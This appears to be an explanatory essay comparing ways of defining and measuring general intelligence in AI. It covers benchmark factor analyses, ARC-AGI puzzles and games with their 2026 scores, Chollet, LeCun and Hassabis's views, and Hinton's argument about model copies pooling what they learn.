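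The framework has not yet produced a verdict on AI. The paper's three profiles describe invented systems, and half the faculties lack good tests. Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the 2025 update of DeepMind's older scale of AGI levels rated AI as "emerging" and not yet "competent".

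### Generality and a common factor

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) splits general intelligence into capability and generality. Capability is roughly how much an agent can do. Generality is how its successes are spread over tasks of different difficulty, and an agent is fully general if it can do everything up to some level of difficulty. For example, a test might have 100 problems, ten at each of ten levels of difficulty. An agent that solves every problem in the five easiest levels and none above is more general than one that solves five problems at every level, although both solve 50.

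Separating capability from generality describes current AI's uneven abilities better than a total score does. A model that can prove a famous conjecture but cannot write the proof up clearly has high capability and low generality. But someone has to rank the tasks by difficulty, and a ranking based on what people find hard will make almost any machine look less general than a person.

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in another sense, to describe the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. A single common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. If something similar held for AI, a few tests could stand in for many. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a stronger common factor in AI benchmark scores, which accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024. That figure fell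 to 64% among models released from September 2024, when developers began to train models specifically for reasoning. But the later group contained only four models, and Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm a change.

Larger samples suggest that the common factor persists. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 leaderboard. One component accounted for 79% of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a figure of almost 70% for a different collection of tests, though up to three factors passed its statistical check.

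What the factor stands for is another matter. *Quantifying construct validity* suggests model size.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues from statistical models of benchmark scores that larger models do better on most tests and that the common factor mainly reflects their size. Companies now rarely publish the size of their best models, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor, and removing its influence lowered that factor's share of the common variation by 14.9 percentage points. Zhu also found that several factors together predicted a model's score on a left-out benchmark slightly better than one factor did, at least with the linear methods that fitted best.

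None of this shows that AI is broad, because factor analysis works on differences between the systems tested and can't reveal that they all lack an ability. If every model scored zero for storing memories, the common factor would look just as strong. Krakauer adds that models are not a natural population like people. They share much of their training data, each improves on its predecessors, and companies tune them to known benchmarks.

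### Why the profile is uneven

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) attributes the unevenness of AI abilities to training data. Developers train models on what people write and record, which captures little of some abilities. A person who solves a hard problem may spend an hour noticing mistakes and changing approach, but usually publishes only the solution. Metacognition, flexibility, and much of social and emotional life are therefore scarce in the data. The benchmarks that companies publish also rarely test them, so the gaps often go unnoticed.

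For example, Mineault and colleagues asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practising three chess positions with checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, including code that let users drag the pieces, but most often filled the page with impossible positions. Claude Code had already loaded a chess library that could have checked them. A novice programmer might struggle with the code, but would probably try out the finished page.

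They also looked at how success falls as tasks get longer. If a model had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time would be $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$ times the length at which it succeeds half the time. The actual ratio has been about 0.2 since GPT-4. For people it is 0.04, so their success falls much more gradually, perhaps because they catch and repair mistakes. This gap has held models back less than one might expect. The length at which they succeed half the time grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, while the ratio hardly changed.

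Missing training data is a plausible cause of poor self-checking, but a weaker explanation for the score of zero on storing memories. A model whose weights stay fixed after release would have that problem whatever its training data contained.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers a mathematical account in which unevenness needs no special cause. Tasks lie along a line, and the model knows the right answer at randomly scattered points. Between two neighbouring known points, $a$ and $b$, it has to interpolate, and its expected squared error at a task $x$ is

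$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

The error is zero at the known points and greatest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap. Users also encounter large gaps more often than the average gap size suggests. Gans compares the known points to the supports of a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the walk across is on long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8$ metres.

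Doubling the number of supports shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres. Every error gets smaller, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the long spans. In this model, a larger AI is better everywhere but just as uneven. That conclusion assumes new knowledge is added at random, whereas companies can aim their training at known weaknesses. Random gaps would also scatter failures across every subject. They could explain why an AI answers one legal question correctly and a similar one wrongly, but not why it gets full marks in mathematics and zero in a whole area of memory.

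### Whether tests for people suit machines

CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people, but a machine can have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) give an example in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, using a working memory test in which players search boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid reopening boxes that cannot contain one. Eleven people scored 0.88 out of 1 on the hard picture version, and about 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the full record, yet several scored near zero on the hard pictures. GPT-5 improved from 0.63 to 0.99 on one version when the researchers added text describing what the picture already showed. Low scores on the test thus pointed to forgetting in people and to trouble using pictures in models.

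How researchers adapt a test can even reverse the result. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for adaptation, which they illustrate with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where a player has to work out an unstated sorting rule that changes without warning. Haznitrama and colleagues gave their own version to ten models, including GPT-5, and the models did better on it than on any other test they took. When the test used text instead of pictures, the top models matched or beat the human range.

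*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes the theory from how AI researchers applied it. Psychologists settled on the broad abilities long before anyone tested chatbots, so nobody could have picked them to make a model look good or bad. AI researchers adapted the tests and chose equal weights later, so those choices could have been made with a model's results in mind.

The best reply to the objection is that many items on the checklist are useful tasks in their own right. If a user asks for last week's shopping list and the assistant cannot recall the list, it lacks an ability that an ordinary adult has, however its memory works. Burnell and colleagues likewise look only at what a system can do, not how it does it.

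That reply is weaker for speed. Reaction time is used in people as an indirect measure of something about the brain, but in a chatbot it may depend more on the company's servers. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties partly for this reason, though they would still measure it. Leaving it out raises GPT-5's average only from 57% to 60%, and leaving out memory storage as well raises it to 67.5%. Most of the remaining shortfall comes from working memory, vision and invented facts, which would matter in almost any job.

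## The view that learning new tasks is what counts

A checklist like the one by Hendrycks and colleagues mostly records what a system can already do. Some researchers think this is the wrong thing to count. They think an AI has broad ability if it can quickly learn tasks that nobody prepared it for, and that a long list of existing skills may only show how much training its developers paid for. They usually compare one copy of a model with one person, both facing a new task.

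The two camps that hold this view disagree about whether people have general intelligence. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles described below, thinks people do and wants to measure how close machines come to it. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta in late 2025 to start his own company, thinks people are specialists too.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet set out his definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Intelligence, he proposed, is the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. Efficiency is relative to the system's priors (the relevant knowledge it starts with) and its experience (what it sees while learning). It also depends on generalization difficulty, meaning how far the situations it must handle differ from those it has practised. The full definition measures these quantities by the lengths of computer programs.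 Without the weights and technical details, it comes to roughly this:

$$\text{intelligence} \;\approx\; \text{average over tasks of}\;\; \text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Suppose two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten thousand. They are equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently. A third person also needs only ten hands, but has played a nearly identical game for years. This person gets less credit than the first because they started with more of the skill.

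Developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data, so the skill alone reveals little about how well the system would handle something else. Chollet's example is chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that could also have been used to learn many other skills. A chess program's developers may have put all their effort into chess, in which case its skill is evidence of their intelligence, not the program's. Chollet concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn many different things.

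*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in the form of a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. A more practical problem, when comparing ranges of ability, is that a skill still counts even if training it cost a billion dollars. Someone who needs a contract translated doesn't care how many contracts the translator had to read first. Chollet accepts that performance is the right measure when people want only the specified task done. Learning efficiency matters for tasks nobody has listed yet, so his definition is better for predicting how far a system's range could grow than for counting what it can do today.

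### The argument that people are specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, agree with Chollet that learning matters more than a stock of skills, but they object to calling human learning general. They argue that people are good at what evolution selected for, such as walking and seeing, and poor at much else. People seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. The paper gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, who seems superb at chess only because other people are so bad at it. In a podcast that The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said people are bad at chess because playing well requires searching through a branching tree of possible moves, and they have too little memory for that.

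Decent evidence suggests that human skill is narrow even among experts. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) collects studies in which neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart cases and radiologists were no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Expert bridge players had more trouble than weaker players adapting to arbitrary rule changes. In a classic experiment, people read about a general who splits up an army to approach a fortress by several roads, and then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to send weak rays from several directions. In one version, only 3 of 15 people found this answer without a hint that the story was relevant. In another version, everyone who got the hint solved the problem.

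These studies test how well old skills transfer to new problems. They don't show that people can learn only a few kinds of thing, since a neurologist who trained in cardiology would presumably get better at heart cases. Kilov's evidence therefore supports the claim that people *become* specialists more than the claim that their ability to learn is specialised. It also counts against the remark in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) that human reasoning, unlike a model's, is not bound by knowledge of the subject.

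### The "no free lunch" theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on a mathematical result from 1997, the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. For example, a learner might know whether each of three mushrooms is edible or poisonous and have to guess about a fourth. If every combination of answers for the four mushrooms is equally likely, the fourth is edible in exactly half of the combinations that fit the first three, so every method of guessing is right half the time. A method can beat chance only by assuming some regularity, such as that mushrooms that look similar are usually either all edible or all poisonous. If similar-looking mushrooms instead tend to differ in this respect, that method does worse than chance.

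The theorem is a good argument against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a finite amount of energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each.

They also use the theorem to argue for specialised machines, but that argument is much less convincing. They write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry, and point to AlphaFold as a success of concentrating on one problem. But the theorem averages over all conceivable problems, nearly all of which have no pattern to learn. The problems people care about have a lot in common. Objects persist, arithmetic works everywhere, and the same languages describe most of these problems. One system could be good at all of them without contradicting the theorem.

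Whether one system would be worse than two specialists is an empirical question. Goldfeder and colleagues cite cases where training on one task harms another, but they accept that training on related tasks can help, and that a large model can match the specialists if it sends different requests to different specialised parts of itself. To the user, such a model is one system with a wide range. The October 2026 mathematics results, in which one OpenAI model produced proofs in dozens of fields, also suggest that separate specialists are unnecessary, at least within mathematics.

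The proposed replacement for AGI is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. The measure of progress is how fast it learns. This range of tasks is wider than most definitions of AGI require, although the name suggests something more modest. An SAI specialises when it learns a particular job, but it remains able to learn others.

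Goldfeder and colleagues do not specify in their definition what makes a task useful. "Speed" is also ambiguous, because a system may need few examples but a great deal of computation, or few hours but millions of practice runs. They criticise other definitions for being impossible to assess, and theirs would be easier to assess if it specified a unit for measuring speed.

### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

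In December 2025, Hassabis called LeCun "just plain incorrect" for saying on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", and objected that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. The Decoder reports that Hassabis accepted the practical point behind "no free lunch", that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. He claimed only that a brain could in principle learn anything computable. He also thought it more remarkable that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all than that they play it imperfectly.

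Goldfeder and colleagues point out that real brains have limited time and memory. They also deny that they are confusing the two ideas, and they think people have neither kind of intelligence.

LeCun and Hassabis mostly disagree about what "general" means. Both accept that brains are finite and somewhat specialised, and that people can learn an impressive variety of things. LeCun calls that variety narrow compared with all possible problems, while Hassabis calls it extremely general compared with everything else known in the universe. Neither comparison helps to rank people against current AI, and Hassabis himself says that both brains and AI models are approximate universal computers.

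They do disagree about what language models can become. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said existing systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI and that one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary. He named learning from a few examples, continual learning and better long-term memory among the gaps. LeCun said that language models would never reach human-level AGI, because they cannot build a world model that connects cause and effect and so cannot plan by predicting what their actions will do. His claim can be tested, and two months later the ARC Prize Foundation released a test of almost exactly that ability.

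### From puzzles to games

The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks. In the first, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects and symmetry, so that prior knowledge helps as little as possible. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. For years, language models solved very few of them. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

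ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles that take people about five minutes each. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the first benchmark and 95.8% on the second in November 2026.

Some of that skill may come from training on similar puzzles rather than from an ability to learn new tasks. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the grids consisted of numbers and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. The foundation suspects that developers, intentionally or not, trained their models on enormous numbers of similar puzzles. A program can generate and check such puzzles by the million, so keeping the test puzzles secret is not enough to prevent this kind of training.

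ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the grid changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the keys do, what the coloured shapes are and what counts as winning. One game, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The games avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The secret games are deliberately different from the 25 public ones.

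The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, its score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count as actions.

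### What 100% means for people

The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least some people finished each one. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. As many as eight of the ten could therefore fail a game that qualified, though six or more people finished many of the games. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so those who got stuck don't affect it. A score of 100% requires finishing every game about as efficiently as a typical successful player. An average person would score lower, because the benchmark compares one AI system with a composite of the people who succeeded.

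The best score at launch in March 2026 was 0.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This low score mostly reflects levels it didn't complete, rather than the squared penalty for slow play. The foundation stops a run once an AI has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so every completed level earns at least $(1/5)^2 = 4\%$. A total of 0.5% therefore means that Opus 4.6 completed at most an eighth of the levels, counted by their weight in the score.

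It is less clear that the models failed because they couldn't learn. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of text-based discovery games, includes an experiment with five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level of all five. The copies are not exact, because some of the original logic is spatial, and the public games are easier than the secret ones. Still, the result suggests that much of the early failure came from trouble reading the grid.

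### Scores in 2026

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly after the summer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still had GPT-5.5 at 0.43%. Faisal (2026) reports the November results for the standard setup in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Month of 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
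| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize lists a score of 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the setup, but the setup must be an adapted one because the standard score is lower.

The two setups use the same model with the same weights, but differ in what it can remember during a game. Under the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that this setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning and deleted the oldest part of the history when it grew too long. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning between moves and summarises old material instead of deleting it.

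Reasoning effort matters much less once the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that scores across six levels of reasoning effort range from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right to warn against comparing scores across the two setups when ranking models, but its headline is misleading about what the model can do. The model scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none", so there was presumably little private reasoning to preserve, and a fuller record of the game seems to have been enough for a high score.

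The adapted setup is fairer for a comparison with people, because the human players remembered their previous moves and did not have to start again from a note. The foundation had a good reason to be strict at first, since software written for specific games can hide a model's weakness. With one such program, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The adapted setup, however, contains no strategies for ARC games, and OpenAI uses the same memory features in ChatGPT and its coding agent. ARC Prize now reports both scores, though it still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard setup.

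### What the scores say about learning

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI began to finish the games. It found instead that leading models usually played about as efficiently as people, or better, once they had worked out a game's rules.

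The model also recorded its findings in its own shorthand, noting the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the order of planned moves. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that language models cannot connect causes to effects well enough to plan, though his main concern was the physical world, which is far messier than a grid that changes only when the player acts. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of language models, was impressed by these symbolic models of the games. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) still denied that the score proved AGI and said the key question was how robust the ability is.

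The AI needed fewer actions than people, but its computation was expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, which is roughly 27 times the $13 or so that human testers received per game attempted, before bonuses. Whether the AI learned faster than people therefore depends on whether speed is measured in moves or in money, and the definition of SAI does not specify which to use.

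Chollet's own definition raises a different problem, because it divides by priors as well as experience. ARC Prize can count a model's moves, but not the similar games in the model's training data. Keeping the test games secret makes simple memorization unlikely, but developers could still have trained a model on thousands of imitations until it became good at such games in general. ARC Prize itself warned about this at launch.

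ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone and a step change, but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. This is closer to inventing chess, Hassabis's example, than to playing it.

### Learning after release

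A person's typical attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game takes about seven minutes. People also learn over months and years, and keep most of what they learn. Whether AI systems do the same after release depends on where they store what they learn.

The simplest place for a model to learn is its context, the text it can read during a conversation or task. Summarising earlier text lets the model work for much longer than the context would otherwise allow, though it loses some detail. But the model doesn't keep what it learns this way after the task ends, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories.

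Written notes last longer than what an agent holds in its context. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition agent built on an open Qwen model. While playing, it saves files with the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and scripts it can reuse, and it goes back to them when its context fills up. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training on the test games. Everything it learned during a game was in its context and the files.

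Notes can store skills as well as facts. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write code, the model built a small program for navigating the maze game, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols. If such a program is saved, any other copy of the model with access to the file can run it. Notes are less useful for skills that nobody can put into words or code. A piano tuner or a wine taster improves through thousands of small corrections, and someone who read their notes would not gain their skill.

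Skills of that kind probably require changing the weights, which small models have done in ARC competitions since 2024. In "test-time training", a program briefly trains the network on a puzzle's examples before it answers. This brought the best competition score on the first benchmark to 53.5% that year. Adapting a small network to one puzzle is much easier than letting a large model learn from months of varied work without losing what it has already learned. Hassabis still listed continual learning among the missing abilities in January 2026, and there is little public evidence that any leading model has since begun to update its own weights in everyday use. In late 2026, a model can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, but it can use what it learned a week later only if it saved that to a file and something prompts it to open the file.

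## The view that all copies of a model should be judged together

A test such as ARC-AGI-3 measures what one copy of a model can do. But developers run thousands of copies at once, and what the copies learn together can also be compared with what a person learns in a lifetime. The best-known argument for this comparison comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Hinton had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain. He said he left Google in 2023 partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence.

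### Hinton's argument

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton starts from the fact that digital software is separate from the machine it runs on. Two computers with the same weights run exactly the same model. Hinton calls digital models immortal because if one computer breaks, its owner can load the weights onto another. A person's knowledge depends on the peculiarities of their own brain and is lost when that brain dies.

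Developers rely on exact copying when they train a model. They load the same weights onto many machines and feed each copy different text. Each copy calculates how its own weights should change to absorb what it has just read. Then all the copies apply the average of these changes, a step that Hinton jokingly describes as "very democratic" in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, an extract from an interview with Alex Kantrowitz. With $N$ copies, and $\Delta_i$ for the change that copy $i$ calculates, the update is

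$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i$$

Suppose one copy has read about chemistry, and its calculation would raise a certain weight by 0.04. Another copy has read Hungarian poetry, and its calculation would lower the same weight by 0.02. Both copies then raise the weight by the average, 0.01. They do this for every weight and end up identical again, each slightly better at both chemistry and Hungarian. In ordinary training this happens after every small batch of text.

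The averaging makes sense only because a given weight does the same job in every copy. No two brains are wired alike, so even if we knew the strength of every connection in a physicist's brain, we could not use that knowledge to teach anyone physics. People have to teach each other by talking and demonstrating. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown quotes Hinton's example of quantum mechanics, in which passing on what he had learned would be "a long, painful process".

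Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In a 2025 lecture, summarised on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, he said that the copies are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. Both figures are rough estimates, and he didn't derive them from a count of facts.

With the simplest training method, the average of the copies' changes is exactly the change that a single copy would calculate if it read all the batches itself before updating. A thousand copies therefore end up with the same weights as one copy working alone, but much sooner. After training, each copy holds everything that all of them learned. Hinton's argument explains why a *single* copy knows so much, and that advantage counts in full when one copy is compared with one person.

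### How much the copies share

Hinton told Kantrowitz that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they average. Speech is much slower. *Hinton*, a set of notes on one of his lectures, gives about 100 bits per sentence, and the blog Jason vs the Noise (2026) describes people sharing "a few hundred bits of speech". At 100 bits per sentence, a trillion bits is ten billion sentences. Someone who spoke one sentence every five seconds without stopping would need about 1,600 years to say them.

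This overstates how much the copies learn from each other. The message is a trillion bits long because a copy has to send a number for every weight, even if it has read only one new sentence. If it reads 100,000 sentences between two averagings, those sentences contain about ten million bits by the same estimate. The weight change comes entirely from that text and from weights the other copies already have, so it can't contain more new information than the text did. At most one part in 100,000 of the message is new information.

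The advantage is still very large. In one step, each copy passes on the effect of reading 100,000 sentences and receives the same from thousands of others, which is far more than a lecture can convey. But people wrote most of those sentences. Before any developer trained a model on them, people had already pooled a great deal of what they knew through books, articles and websites, about 100 bits at a time.

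Hinton also argues from the number of connections. Digital Scholarship quotes him telling the journalist Scott Pelley that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots held far more knowledge. He took this to suggest that they have a much better way of getting knowledge into the connections. The comparison is decent evidence that chatbots store more facts per connection, but weaker evidence that they learn better, because a model is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and much of the brain handles seeing, moving and keeping the body alive.

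### Copies as a workforce

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described similar advantages in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), before large language models existed. In the passage reprinted as AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he points out that children are born helpless and remember nothing of what their parents learned, whereas software can be copied quickly and exactly. A billion copies of a program could synchronise their databases so that every copy knew whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour. Bostrom also expected a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, to avoid the coordination problems of large groups of people who want different things.

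He used the term "collective superintelligence" for a system of many smaller minds that together do far better than any existing mind or organisation across many general domains. This is a much harder standard than outperforming one person, since companies, universities and states already do that. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains that such collectives are especially good at work that can be split into parts and done at the same time. Finding a single fact on the internet does not split up well, and ten people searching at once would probably find it only a bit sooner than one, according to the guide.

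A commenter on the guide argued that the same limit appears in science. By this commenter's count, the number of scientists grew at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000, while the number of significant advances hardly changed. Others replied that the early scientists had made the easy discoveries. Both explanations fit the figures, so we can't infer much from the history of science about what a billion copies would discover.

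The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel applied the idea to business in 2025, in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines Google with a million AI engineers, each with all the skill and unwritten know-how of its best human engineers. A central AI modelled on Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would send out specialised versions of itself and absorb what each of them learned. Patel thinks averaging weight changes would be a crude way to do this, and suggests written summaries, direct exchange of a network's internal signals, or precise edits to the weights instead. He is only 25% sure that firms will work like this, and he is writing about future systems that can do basically anything a human can.

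Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave this view its most famous image, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats a definition of "powerful AI" from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Such a model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. Its owner can run millions of instances, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a human, on separate tasks or together. Amodei asks readers to picture the country as 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate.

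Patel and Amodei both assume that a single copy can already do nearly everything and that a million copies do a million times as much of it, so in their accounts copying increases the amount of work done but not the range of abilities. Copying would widen the range if the copies became different from each other, and both expect some of this. Patel thinks the versions would specialise in skills while sharing most facts, because facts take so little space to store, and Amodei mentions groups of instances with extra training for particular tasks. But versions with different training have different weights, so they are related models rather than copies in the strict sense.

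### One or all, on each side

There are two choices to make, one about machines and one about people, and they give four comparisons.

| | One person | All people |
|---|---|---|
| **One copy** | The choice of Hendrycks and colleagues. The copy knows more subjects; the person has a body and lasting new memories. | The hardest comparison for the machine. People together have every human ability by definition. |
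| **All copies** | Hinton's "thousands of times more than any one person". The easiest comparison for the machine. | Closest to Bostrom's standard. The copies would have to match surgery, plumbing and thousands of languages as well as desk work. |

Comparing all copies of a model with one person favours the model because it combines the abilities of every copy but counts only one human's. No single person can remove an appendix, replumb a house and speak Quechua, Welsh and Tamil, but humanity as a whole can. A fair comparison would count every human trade and language, including many languages with hardly any written text for a model to learn from.

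The measured breadth of a model's abilities depends much more on whether it is compared with one person or with everyone than on whether one copy or all copies are counted. Suppose that, out of 1,000 kinds of task, a typical adult can do 300, a model can do 500, and humanity as a whole can do all 1,000. The model can do more than the adult but less than humanity. Running a million copies changes neither result, because they can all do the same 500 tasks, and a task that one copy can't do, such as stitching a wound, is still missing. Repeated attempts and teamwork can add some tasks, but people differ from each other far more than identical copies do.

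The number of copies does affect how much work a model can do. A million copies can answer a million legal questions while a lawyer answers one, and a government worried about cyberattacks would be right to care about that. Amodei's image of a country of geniuses suits this purpose, because he asks what a national security adviser should fear from such a country. The number of geniuses and their speed matter as much to that question as what any one of them can do.

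It can still be reasonable to compare the pooled knowledge with one person's. Someone who opens a single chat window can draw on everything the copies learned in training, while someone who hires an accountant doesn't also get the knowledge of a doctor and an electrician. But people seldom work alone. A family doctor who finds a suspicious lump refers the patient to a surgeon, so the practical alternative to the chatbot is often several specialists.

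Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately chose one educated adult as their standard, rather than "a superhuman aggregate" of what all educated adults know and can do. They say they are measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". This is the right choice for finding out what a model lacks that ordinary people have, but it hides most of the advantage Hinton describes. GPT-5 already had nearly full marks for general knowledge, so a model that knew a hundred times as much could gain only one more point.

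### What copies learn after release

Brown reports Hinton's 2023 statement that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it". This describes training well but is misleading about the chatbots people use. If a user explains a family recipe to one copy of a chatbot, another copy in a stranger's conversation later has no access to it, because the weights of both copies are fixed.

In late 2026, a model's weights were still normally frozen after training. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, November 2026) begins, "A language model is trained once and frozen." *In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives a reason for this besides the cost of computing. After a model's release, other people test it, attack it to find weaknesses, build software around it and sometimes formally approve it. All of this work applies to one set of weights, so changing them puts the approval in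 doubt. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without altering the released file.

The closest thing to Hinton's picture in a commercial product comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses to it and can produce a new version every five hours. For an earlier model, which suggests code as a programmer types, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next round, a pace it called fast for the industry. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor thus used the interactions of thousands of copies with thousands of users to update one set of weights, and every user benefited. But the company does the retraining, each copy stays fixed until the next version arrives, and the retraining only covers writing code.

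In a laboratory experiment, Liu gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its own graded answers and a way to run itself. The model worked out what was going wrong and edited its weights directly, without ordinary training, which made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen. Its accuracy kept rising over eight consecutive sessions. Smaller models in one family either made no edits or damaged themselves. However, the experiment tested one model improving alone, with no pooling between copies.

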